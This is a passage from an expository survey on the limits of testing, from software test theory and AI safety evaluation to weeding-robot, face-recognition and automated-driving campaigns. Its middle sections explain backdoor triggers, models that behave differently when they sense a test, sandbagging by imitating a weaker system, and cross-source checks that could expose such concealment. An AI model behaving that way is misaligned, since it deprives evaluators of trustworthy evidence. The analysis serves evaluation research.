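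Three years later, Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors without covering every input. Their theorem concerns the criterion by which a tester chooses a set of tests, for example that the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. The criterion has to meet two conditions:

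- It is consistent: if the program passes one set of tests that satisfies the criterion, it passes every such set. (Goodenough and Gerhart called this "reliability", but it has nothing to do with failure rates.)
- It is valid: for every error in the program, at least one set of tests that satisfies the criterion can reveal it.

The proof starts with a program that passes one set. Consistency means that it passes all of them, and validity means that one of them would reveal an error if the program had one. None does, so the program has no error.

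Ordinary criteria rarely meet both conditions. Suppose that a program should square a number but doubles it. The input 2 gives the right answer, 4, while the input 3 gives 6 instead of 9. Either input runs every statement and so satisfies the criterion that every statement be run, but only 3 reveals the error, so the criterion isn't consistent for this program. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples to show that even running every path through a program is usually not enough.

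Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no computable method can find a reliable set of tests for every program. A set is reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program has one. Such a set exists for every program and needs only one input. If the program is wrong, an input on which it fails will do, and if it is right, any input will do. It is hard to find that input without already knowing whether the program is right. A method that could do so for every program would let a computer decide whether any two programs always give the same output, which is impossible in general.

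According to Zhu and colleagues, Weyuker and Ostrand raised another objection, that for any given program, every criterion meets at least one of the two conditions. Showing that a criterion meets one condition is therefore no progress by itself. For example, a criterion that allows only the input 2 is consistent for the faulty squaring program, because the program always passes, but it will never reveal the error.

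Guarantees become possible again when the tester can limit what the program might be. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that a finite number of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the set, because a good test can eliminate half of the remaining candidates. Twenty such tests reduce a million programs to one. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* also restricts the problem because the general problem has no solution. It covers only control structures that a finite-state machine can model.

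This kind of restriction helps little for a neural network. A network of fixed design with a billion 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the base-2 logarithm is 16 billion. The proof also requires a correct program for comparison, which nobody has for most AI tasks.

### Inputs that are rare in tests and common in use

The software theorems concern perfect correctness. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, instead asks how far a tester's estimate of an AI model's risk can be from the true risk. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on certain inputs, called triggers. A trigger can be an ordinary condition rather than a secret code. In one of Srivastava's examples, testers rarely drive a car in snow, but a buyer in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip.

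Each output has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst outcome), and the risk is the average loss in use. The result depends on four quantities:

- ε, the share of triggers among test inputs
- δ, the share of triggers among inputs in use
- L, the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs
- m, the number of tests, which the tester draws independently from the test inputs

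In the proof, the two models can give different outputs on a test only if the input is a trigger, which has a probability of at most ε. The chance that m tests contain no trigger is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case the outputs are identical, so the tester has no basis for giving the two models different risk estimates, even though their true risks differ by at least δL.

Srivastava then treats the tester's estimate as a verdict for whichever model has the closer risk. A wrong verdict means an error of at least δL/2. When the outputs are identical, any verdict is right for one model and wrong for the other, so on average it is wrong half the time. Multiplying the three factors gives

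expected error ≥ (δL/2) × (1/2) × (1 − ε)ᵐ = (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for at least one of the two models, whatever method the tester uses.

Suppose one test input in 10,000 is a trigger (ε = 0.0001), half of the inputs in use are triggers (δ = 0.5), and the unsafe model always fails on triggers and never on anything else (L = 1). The chance that 1,000 tests include no trigger is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The true risk is either 0 or 0.5, so an error of 0.11 is large.

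The bound could be twice as high. A tester who meets no trigger does best to report a risk of 0.25, halfway between the two possibilities, and is then off by 0.25 in either case. The smallest achievable error is therefore 0.25 × 0.905, or about 0.23.

By the rule of three, 1,000 passes support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That claim is true of the unsafe model on inputs like those in the test, where it fails 0.01% of the time, but in use it fails on half of its inputs. Running more tests of the same kind helps slowly, because the first trigger appears after 10,000 tests on average. The tester needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one, at which point the bound falls to 0.006. Sampling from real use would help far more, because the first trigger would appear after two tests on average.

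### Testers who choose their own queries

A tester can also choose each query in the light of earlier answers, and one who suspects that snow is a problem can simply test in snow. Srivastava's theorem for such adaptive testers therefore uses triggers without any pattern. A hash function, which scrambles inputs in a way that looks random, scatters the triggers over the whole input space. Any new query then has the same probability ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester chooses it, and m queries find one with a probability of at most mε. The expected error is at least

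(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers this is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. It is smaller because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The unsafe model's risk is then only 0.0001, so a tester who reports no risk is off by only that amount. The theorem is therefore valid but gives little cause for alarm. The theorem also doesn't apply to triggers with a pattern, such as snow, where the outcome depends on whether the tester thinks of trying that pattern.

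Triggers can be common in use and still have no visible pattern only if somebody knows where they are. Srivastava's cryptographic theorem covers this case using a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever holds the key can make every input in use a trigger, while a tester without it can do only negligibly better than guessing after any feasible number of queries. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also fails if the tester can perform the easy direction of the calculation, which is enough to construct a trigger.

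Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already used cryptography in *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models* (2022). Srivastava says the two results address different threats. In the 2022 paper, somebody plants the backdoor during training, whereas in Srivastava's theorem, somebody with secret information constructs the triggers when the model is in use. Both results are about sabotage. Ordinary gaps in testing, such as those a driver might meet in a snowy region, don't involve a secret key, so neither result implies that they are harder to find.

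All of Srivastava's lower bounds are worst-case results, and Srivastava states that they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. They also assume that the safe and unsafe models give exactly the same outputs on everything except triggers. Real faults may cause milder errors on similar inputs. For example, a car that drives badly in snow may brake a little late in heavy rain, and testers could notice this before they test it in snow. Jones and colleagues' method of forecasting rare outputs relies on such early signs.

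### How much looking inside adds

Srivastava also argues that white-box access overcomes these barriers. The evaluator uses a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the input is a trigger. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other inputs it recognises, minus 1, so that a perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. To estimate the risk to within t, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, it is enough to have

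m = (18/(γ²t²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and as many from the test distribution.

But the black-box testers had no samples from real use. With such samples, they could score the outputs and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses in the proof, shows that ln(2/η)/(2t²) samples would be enough. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738 outputs, while the white-box formula requires about 39,500 samples of each kind even with a perfect probe. Neither figure is the smallest possible, but the comparison shows that the improvement comes from the samples from real use.

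Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes also contains an algebraic error, because the last step of a proof drops a factor. Suppose that 10% of real inputs are triggers, the model fails on all of them and on nothing else, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The true risk is 0.1, but the published formulas give 0.012, however many samples the evaluator collects. When the algebra is corrected and all the samples come from real use, the probe's readings cancel out and the estimate is the average loss of the outputs, which a black-box tester could calculate without the probe.

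When nobody can score outputs from real use, for instance because the harm appears months later, a probe could still show how common triggers are. But the evaluator would have to learn from the tests how much harm triggers cause, and at ε = 0.0001 only about four of the 39,500 test inputs would be triggers. A probe might also help to search for triggers, but the theorem doesn't cover this, so the case for white-box access has to rest on other evidence.

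### Systems that respond to signs of a test

Srivastava's triggers can be any inputs that testers rarely use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems whose behaviour depends on signs that they are being tested. In the paper, an "alignment hypothesis" is a description of how a system would behave in every possible interaction. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about whether a test is under way. The signal could be the style of the prompts, and it doesn't have to be completely reliable.

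Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses normatively indistinguishable if they predict the same distribution of results under the evaluator's protocol. The theorem assumes that the tests are finite, that behaviour may depend on the signal, and that the possible systems include some that comply only when the signal is present. Good results then show only that the system is one of those that comply under test, but not which one.

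Srivastava's terms apply here if the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test. If the signs are perfectly clear, ε = 0 and δ = 1, and the bound is L/4 no matter how many tests the evaluator runs. But Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't include these rates, so it can't be used to calculate the size of the error for a given system.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation. Its behaviour changed when prompts conveyed the same purpose only implicitly. The experiment shows that ordinary supervised training can deliberately create such a system. How often models recognise tests without such training would have to be measured separately.

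The theorem applies both to a system that has merely overfitted to the style of benchmarks and to one that pursues a different aim when nobody is testing it, because the test results are the same. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would need information beyond inputs and outputs. Evaluators could instead mix test scenarios into real traffic so that nothing distinguishes the two. The system's behaviour then can't depend on whether it is being tested, and the results are again an ordinary sample of its behaviour in use.

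Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sets a higher standard for trust. He holds that properties such as respect for norms require an agent to act intentionally, understand the norms and answer for its actions, and that studies using behavioural criteria don't establish this. Even a complete record of a system's outputs would not show whether it meets that standard, though someone who only wants to know how often the system will fail doesn't need to know this.

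### What the evaluator can tell apart

An evaluator's ability to notice differences also limits what a test can show. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes the evaluator and the system by the inputs each can tell apart. Each divides the possible inputs into groups and treats all inputs in a group as the same. Mahran's main assumption is that a system's output depends on the input only through its group. The same input therefore always gets the same reply, and the system keeps no memory between tests.

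Suppose an evaluator who can tell grass from clover, but not white clover from red, tests a plant-recognition system. A system that distinguishes all three plants can answer "clover" for both kinds, just like a system that can't tell them apart. But a system that confuses grass with clover has to give the same answer to both, so it gets one of them wrong when the evaluator tests both. The test can therefore expose a system that makes coarser distinctions than the evaluator, but can easily miss one that makes finer distinctions.

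Mahran's theorems generalize this. A system that draws every distinction the evaluator draws can tell inputs apart well enough to pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided that each input has at least one acceptable reply. Mahran defines an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot tell apart from that input. No other test the evaluator can grade reveals more about which inputs the system can tell apart. A system that passes the echo test on every input draws at least the evaluator's distinctions, but it may draw any number of others.

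This result concerns discrimination, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence. For example, a program that can only copy its input passes every echo test. The guarantee also requires the evaluator to try every input. Passing a test on a finite sample shows only that the system passes on the inputs in that sample.

Mahran uses the same theory to derive a result about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. If a strong system exactly imitates a weaker one, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell them apart. This is close to a tautology, since identical behaviour gives identical evidence. The theorem shows that a suitable imitation exists, but not that a real system could compute it. The system would also need to know how the weaker one behaves, including its mistakes.

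An exact imitation on every input would also be harmless while it lasted, because the hidden ability would never appear in use. The ability becomes dangerous if someone later changes the system, or if the system behaves differently outside the test, which requires a trigger or signal of the kind Srivastava and Santos-Grueiro describe. Outputs that look alike only to the evaluator are another danger. An evaluator who can't tell secure code from code with a subtle flaw will accept both, and the difference may matter a great deal to whoever runs the code.

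### What a cooperative system changes

Mahran calls a system cooperative if it passes the echo test whenever it can discriminate between inputs well enough to do so. When a cooperative system fails, the evaluator can conclude that it confuses some pair of inputs that the evaluator can tell apart. Without cooperation, the system might be failing on purpose. Under exhaustive testing, a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment would flag every honestly weaker system and miss every system that successfully poses as the evaluator's equal. Mahran concludes that any safety case that uses behavioural tests alone to argue that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperative.

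In Santos-Grueiro's framework, cooperation would mean that the system ignores signs of a test. Its test results would then show how it behaves on the same inputs in use, though not on inputs that the evaluator never tried. Cooperation makes no difference for Srivastava's car, because the gap in its results comes from too little test driving in snow, not from concealment. Asking a system about its weaknesses may not help either. Mahran shows that when a system can't tell two inputs apart, it gives the same self-report for both, so the report can't reveal that they differ.

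Evaluators who can't assume the system will cooperate need evidence that it doesn't control. Mahran considers an evaluator who checks whether several sources, such as the final answer, the reasoning text and a system log, are consistent with each other. If the system controls one source and can't disturb the others, it can hide only what all the others fail to show. For example, a deletion log that the system can't edit would expose a false claim in the reasoning text that no file was deleted. A further explanation from the same model adds no such check, because the model controls that text too. An interpretability probe can add one if the model can't shape the activations that the probe reads. But a probe may give the same reading for two different internal states, in which case matching readings don't show that the states are the same.

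## Measurement campaigns against annotated references

Black-box testing works best when a task has a measurable answer and an evaluator can test many systems on data that their developers haven't seen. In a measurement campaign, an evaluator with no stake in the systems tests them all with the same protocol and compares their outputs with a reference. LNE did this for weeding robots in the ROSE challenge, and NIST does it for face recognition.

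### Weeding robots on sown plots

The French plan Ecophyto II aimed to halve pesticide use, and weeding machines could replace some of the herbicide. Hoeing between two rows of maize is fairly easy, but weeds inside a row stand within centimetres of the crop. The ROSE challenge, which began in 2018, concerned only these weeds. *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) defines the target as a strip 10 cm wide, centred on the seed line. The French national research agency chose four consortia to compete. LNE ran the evaluation with INRAE, the national agricultural research institute, on four hectares of farmland at Montoldre in central France.

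The organisers wanted real fields that were equally difficult for every robot. They sowed maize and beans along with four weeds: wild mustard and chamomile, which spread sideways, and ryegrass and goosefoot, which grow upright. In 2020 they sowed 27 weed seeds per metre of crop row. LNE's Barbosa explains in *Robotics and sensors at the Service of Ecophyto* that they heated the soil beforehand to prevent natural weeds. A random draw decided which plot each consortium got.

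### Recognising the plants

For the recognition test, all the robots drove along the same rows, in random order and within a short time. They took at least five images per metre and did no weeding. Each robot's software marked the plants it found, and each consortium soon handed over the images and the marks. The organisers then drew 250 images at random for experts to annotate, so no consortium could pick out its easiest images or adjust its marks to the experts' answers. Each consortium used its own cameras, so the score measures the camera and the software together.

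The experts drew an outline around each plant and labelled it as crop or weed. A scoring program paired these plants with the ones that the robot had marked and counted three kinds of error: plants of the wrong type (C), marks where there was no plant (F) and missed plants (M). With N plants in the reference, the estimated global error rate is

EGER = (2C + F + M) / N.

Suppose the experts found 50 plants. The robot identified 38 correctly, mistook 4 weeds for crops, missed 8 plants and marked 5 patches of bare soil as plants. Each misidentified plant counts as two errors, because it amounts to missing one plant and reporting one that wasn't there. The error rate is therefore (8 + 5 + 2 × 4)/50, or 42%.

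The formula weights both confusions equally, but they have different consequences for a farmer. Mistaking a weed for maize leaves the weed standing, whereas mistaking maize for a weed destroys part of the harvest. LNE therefore also reported precision (the share of the robot's detections that are right) and recall (the share of the real plants that it finds) separately for crops and weeds. The program could pair a mark with a plant if they shared a single pixel, so a low error rate doesn't prove that the robot located plants precisely enough to hoe beside them.

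### Removing the weeds

In the weeding test, the organisers placed a yellow plastic disc at the foot of each target weed and a blue one at the foot of each crop plant, so that they could judge the weeding tool separately from the robot's ability to recognise plants. They repeated the same arrangements on every plot, with one, two or three marked weeds between two crop plants, some of them less than 3 cm from the crop. Regnier and colleagues give two scores, the percentage of weeds destroyed and the percentage of crop plants preserved. Both are necessary because a robot could get a perfect score for preserving crops by doing nothing, or for destroying weeds by destroying every plant.

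The complete robot then worked on 23 metres of row without discs. Here the result also depended on decisions, such as when to weed and whether to try to remove a weed that might be too close to a crop plant. The organisers counted the plants before the last run, after it and about three days later. In 2020 they also tried ways to measure working speed, energy use and the degree of automation.

The separate scores help explain the overall one. If a robot recognises 80% of the weeds and destroys 80% of those it aims at, it should destroy about 64% of all the weeds in the field, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. If it destroys only 40%, the developers should look at its decisions or at the link between camera and hoe.

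### Results of the challenge

Messina and colleagues report that the robots had a weeding success rate of 20% to 80%, were slow, and depended on crop growth and weather. For a group of image-analysis campaigns that includes ROSE, they give 60% to 90%. These ranges show that the task was far from solved, but a farmer would also need to know which robot reached 80%, on which crop and in what weather. According to LaBRI's *Challenge Rose-BipBip*, the overall winner was BIPBIP, a consortium with a mechanical weeding tool.

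Researchers from BIPBIP had already published results from their own test of how well their software found the stems of crop plants. *Crop stem detection and tracking for precision hoeing using deep learning* (Lac, Da Costa et al., 2022) reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 94.74% for maize and 93.82% for beans. These scores don't contradict the campaign's lower figures, because the object, the metric and the test were all different. A buyer comparing two machines therefore needs scores from a common protocol.

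The challenge was less suited to measuring progress from year to year. The organisers changed the row spacing and weed density between campaigns, and the pandemic moved the 2020 evaluation from May and June to October. Barbosa contrasts that cold October with the hot September of 2019 and shows a patch of ground where no plants had come up. A robot that scored better in 2020 than in 2019 might have improved, or it might have had an easier field. This affects the ranking within one year less, because all four robots worked in the same season. But each consortium could choose its day according to the weather and the state of the plants, so conditions weren't identical even within one campaign.

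### How far the annotators agree

All these scores depend on people who outline plants and count stems. Regnier and colleagues had two people count the plants independently, and called in a third if the totals differed by more than 10%. The count for one plot of ryegrass could reach 4,700 stems. If one person counted 4,700 before weeding and the other 4,300, the difference would be within the 10% limit. With 2,000 stems left afterwards, the robot would have destroyed 57% of the weeds by the first count and 53% by the second. A lead of three or four points over another robot could therefore come from differences in counting.

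For the images, the organisers gave the annotators a written guide and had a second person annotate a random 10% of them. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of plants to which both people give the same label, but some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people each label 80 of 100 plants as weeds and 20 as crops, and agree on 90 of them. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed on 68% of the plants on average (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. If each had labelled half the plants as weeds, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Having the same person label the plants again on another day shows whether that person is consistent.

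Low agreement between annotators usually means the guide is unclear or the images are too poor, and organisers can fix either problem before they score any robot. High agreement is less informative, because two people can make the same mistake. In ROSE, a program drew a first outline of each plant for the annotators to correct. This saved time, but both annotators may have accepted the same bad outline.

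Messina and colleagues note that human performance often counts as 100% by definition, because people make the reference and leave out the examples they are unsure about. The system is therefore never tested on the plants that confused the experts, although a robot in the field has to handle them.

### Face recognition at NIST

Face recognition avoids much of this difficulty because an evaluator can identify the person in a photograph from the records that came with it, rather than by eye. The records can still contain errors. If they list one person under two names, an algorithm that correctly matches a photograph under one name to a photograph under the other will seem to have made a mistake.

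NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* has two branches, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) for identifying people and another for other kinds of image analysis. Developers submit their algorithms as closed software, which NIST runs on photographs that the developers don't have. FRTE has no closing date, and NIST updates its reports as new algorithms arrive. It covers two tasks. In verification, the algorithm compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as when a traveller presents a passport. In identification, it searches a gallery of many people for one face.

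For each pair of photographs, the algorithm produces a similarity score, and it declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can then make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects. A higher threshold reduces the first and increases the second. An imaginary algorithm tested on a million pairs of different people and 10,000 pairs of the same person might give these results:

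| Threshold | False matches | False match rate | False non-matches | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.001% | 300 | 3% |

A phone's owner may prefer the first row and a border agency the last. No single row gives the algorithm's accuracy, and a developer who quotes only one of the two rates can make the algorithm look as good as they like by moving the threshold. Evaluators therefore set each algorithm's threshold so that all have the same false match rate, and then compare their false non-match rates.

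Identification needs a much stricter threshold than verification, because every person in the gallery is another chance of a false match. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search for a stranger in a gallery of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of a wrong match, if the comparisons are independent. In a gallery of 12 million, the same search would produce 12 wrong matches on average. The false match rate would have to be about one in 1.2 billion to reduce the chance of any wrong match to 1%.

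Such low rates are measurable because each photograph can be compared with every other. The rule of three requires three million error-free comparisons to support a rate below one in a million, and 2,500 people with one photograph each provide 3.1 million pairs. These pairs aren't independent, since each photograph appears in 2,499 of them, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. But NIST has photographs of far more people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, taken under reasonably well-controlled conditions, and three smaller sets of less controlled images.

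### Differences between images and between groups

An algorithm's rank depends on the kind of photographs being compared. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* gives one algorithm's results from the verification report of January 23, 2026. The algorithm ranked 131st when comparing border photographs with kiosk photographs, 146th for pairs of border photographs and 178th when comparing visa photographs with border photographs. It ranked 181st when the head in the border photograph was turned by at least 45 degrees. The developer's previous version had ranked 289th in the visa-to-border comparison.

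A rise of 111 places is progress relative to competitors, but it doesn't measure how many errors the new version avoids. If hundreds of algorithms have almost the same error rate, a tiny improvement can move an algorithm past a hundred others. An unchanged algorithm can also fall in the ranking as better ones arrive. The order at the top can be fairly stable. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an update in which the leaders were largely the same as in the previous report in January, apart from a strong new algorithm from ROC, a returning developer.

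IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of biometric systems, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top identification results in NIST's latest benchmark. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) lists the company's claims, which include first place in every mugshot scenario, one of them with a gallery of 12 million people, and over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 algorithm. A 40% reduction could be a fall from 5% to 3% or from 0.05% to 0.03%, so a buyer would need the error rates themselves and the corresponding false match rates. Suppliers also choose which placements to announce.

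Error rates can also differ between groups of people. A NIST report published in December 2019 measures these differences, which it calls demographic differentials, for nearly 200 algorithms. They matter because the same threshold normally applies to everybody. Suppose an algorithm has an overall false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and nine tenths of the comparisons are between members of a large group whose rate is 0.5 in 100,000. The remaining tenth, from a smaller group, must then have a rate of 5.5 in 100,000, eleven times as high. This difference is almost invisible in the overall rate. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches in the smaller group, but would reject more genuine users in both groups.

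Twins are an extreme case of different people with similar faces, and they are too rare to affect an average much. NIST therefore tested them separately and reported the results in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022).

### Safeguards and their limits

The rules of a campaign protect its results against particular errors:

| Safeguard | Error it prevents |
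|---|---|
| Dry run | A flaw in the protocol spoils the official results, or the organisers change the rules after seeing the scores |
| No prior knowledge of the test data | A system scores well because its developers fitted it to the test |
| Publication afterwards | Nobody outside can check or repeat the measurement |
| Impartial evaluator | The choice of tests or metrics favours one competitor |
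| Several annotators | One person's mistakes or habits become the standard |

Organisers can't always apply these rules fully. The ROSE consortia didn't know where each weed would come up, but they knew the species and the row spacing, received daily pictures of the plots and could adjust their robots on ten metres of row. Their scores therefore measure how well a robot weeds the kind of field its developers prepared for. This is a fair test for a machine that a farmer will set up for a known crop, but it gives little indication of how the machine copes with unfamiliar weeds.

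The evaluator negotiated extensively with the participants while remaining impartial. Barbosa reports that all the participants validated the evaluation plan, and the organisers let them replace the yellow discs with red ones. Such an agreement makes it hard for the losers to complain about the rules, but it could also leave out conditions that none of the competitors handles well. That is a reason for the funder, who represents the eventual users, to define the task.

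Organisers can't publish their test data and also keep it secret for reuse. The images from Montoldre were published, and other researchers have put them to good use. *CropCraft* (2025) used 1,000 of them, taken by three robots in 2019, 2021 and 2022, to test models trained on artificial images. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) includes a dataset from ACRE, the European competition that followed ROSE. But developers can now train on published images, so a high score on them is weaker evidence than it was during the campaign. NIST keeps its main photographs hidden and can reuse them, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

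### Other conditions and the causes of errors

A campaign's error rates apply to the conditions it tested. In REPERE, an earlier LNE campaign on television programmes, face recognition succeeded more than 99% of the time. Messina and colleagues note that the video had good lighting and well-composed shots of people, and warn that such results may not carry over to poor images. They have a similar reservation about ROSE, because the organisers sow the weeds by hand and so have control that farmers don't have.

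The direct way to find out is to test under other conditions. ACRE added a second site near Milan, with different soil and additional crops and weeds. A newer service at Montoldre, agrifoodTEF's *Qualification of Intelligent Weeding Technologies*, instead keeps conditions the same, using a test bench available to developers all year, whatever the weather. This makes it easier to compare two versions of a machine, but it can't show how much a wet spring would slow either one.

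Campaigns are also limited in explaining why a system fails, even when separate scores locate the fault. The ROSE organisers recorded temperature, humidity, light and soil moisture to help interpret the results. Suppose a robot misses twice as many weeds on a sunny afternoon as on a cloudy morning. Glare may have spoiled the camera's images, but the afternoon was also warmer and the leaves may have wilted. To separate these explanations, testers have to change the light while keeping the plants in the same condition.

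## Scenario tests of automated driving

Each decision an automated car makes changes the situation in which it makes the next one, whereas software that labels a weed in a photograph does not change the photograph. A car that brakes late, for example, is closer to the pedestrian a moment later, and moving faster, than one that brakes early. A tester can therefore fix how a scenario begins but not how it unfolds. An annotator also cannot write down one correct path in advance, because many paths are safe.

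*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case as a stimulus made up of the starting state of the car under test, called the ego vehicle, and the movements of everything around it. The car responds with its own sequence of positions and speeds, and an oracle checks the whole record for collisions, traffic violations and other faults.

### A pedestrian crossing at three levels of detail

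The French PRISSMA project sorted its scenarios into functional, logical and concrete ones. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range. For example, the car travels at 5 to 14 metres per second, the pedestrian walks at 0.5 to 3, and the car is 10 to 50 metres away when the pedestrian steps off the kerb. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, so that a tester can run it.

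Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, and the distance is 25 metres. Marliere, Habib and colleagues define time to collision in *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process* as the time left before the car strikes the target if both keep their current speeds. Here it is 25/10, or 2.5 seconds. If the pedestrian walks 2 metres to reach the car's path and another 2 metres to leave it, they are in the path from 1.3 to 2.7 seconds after the start, so a car that doesn't react will hit them.

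A car that takes one second to react covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. To stop within the remaining distance d, it must brake at v²/2d:

| Distance at the start | Time to collision | Distance left after reacting | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 2.5 s | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

The last case is beyond what most cars can do. One functional scenario therefore contains easy, difficult and impossible tests, and a pass rate means little unless the tester states how many there were of each.

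### What counts as a correct response

Suppose the car in the 25-metre case brakes at only 2 m/s². It can't stop before the pedestrian's path, but it reaches the path after 2.84 seconds, 0.17 seconds after the pedestrian has left it. In PRISSMA's track tests, a system passed if it reacted and avoided the collision, so this car would pass. It would fail under a rule that required a one-second safety margin, or under a traffic rule that required cars to give way at a marked crossing.

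Another possible reference is a model of an attentive human driver. If the model driver reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s², they need 18.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s. A car travelling at that speed that hits a pedestrian who stepped out 25 metres ahead has done worse than this driver. At 15 metres the model driver also hits the pedestrian, at 6.3 m/s, so a car that hits them at 4 m/s has done better. The result depends on the assumed reaction time. If it is 1.5 seconds, the model driver needs 23.3 metres to stop, and a crash from 20 metres is no longer necessarily worse than human driving.

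Li and colleagues warn of two kinds of wrong verdict. False rejection occurs when a test demands something the car can't physically do, as in the 15-metre case. False acceptance occurs when the car can pass without adapting its behaviour. For example, if a car drives through a green light without changing speed, the tester can't tell whether it detected the light.

### Autoware.Universe in 14 scenarios

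Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used recorded human driving as their reference. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system meant to drive without human help within a limited domain, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. That domain was urban driving at up to 30 miles an hour, by day and in dry weather.

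The "Driver Licensing Test" has 14 scenarios, including turns, roundabouts and pedestrians, each with varied starting distances and speeds. For cars that cut in, realistic values were taken from 11,701 recorded examples. The braking that each case would require of the automated vehicle was then compared with how hard human drivers had braked. A case was high-risk if it required harder braking than 99% of drivers had used. The test left out cases that needed almost no response and cases in which a collision was unavoidable.

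They ran each case three times. One collision in any run failed the case, and one failed case failed the scenario. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios (the paper's introduction gives eight, but its results table shows six):

| Scenario | Cases passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a marked crossing | 50 of 50 | pass |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 7 of 33 | fail |
| Following another car | 40 of 40 | pass |
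| Another car cuts in | 32 of 46 | fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 0 of 51 | fail |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 of 40 | pass |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 19 of 74 | fail |
| All 14 scenarios | 499 of 723 | 6 passed |

Autoware passed 43% of the scenarios but 69% of the cases. Liu and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases, so neither figure is a success rate for ordinary driving.

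In the pedestrian tests, Autoware failed only away from marked crossings, so a tester who had used only marked crossings would have recorded no failures. In one low-risk case that it failed, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but Autoware waited until it was very close and then braked at no more than 2.5 m/s². In a failed junction test, it started to brake within a second but reached only 3 m/s², when it needed more than 4.3 m/s². The record of speed and braking therefore shows whether a response was too late or too weak, which a count of collisions would not.

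### Estimating a crash rate from simulated traffic

Pass rates on selected cases can't measure how often a car will crash. Liu and colleagues estimated this with a second test, the "Driving Intelligence Test", in which Autoware drove laps of the simulated track among many other vehicles. The simulated drivers sometimes overlooked a car or a traffic light, and the researchers adjusted how often they did so until the simulated crashes resembled those recorded in Michigan from 2016 to 2021.

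Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that simulating it would waste most of the computing time. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent and gives each one less weight to compensate. At each critical moment, the program picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it more likely to act dangerously. The other vehicles behave as usual.

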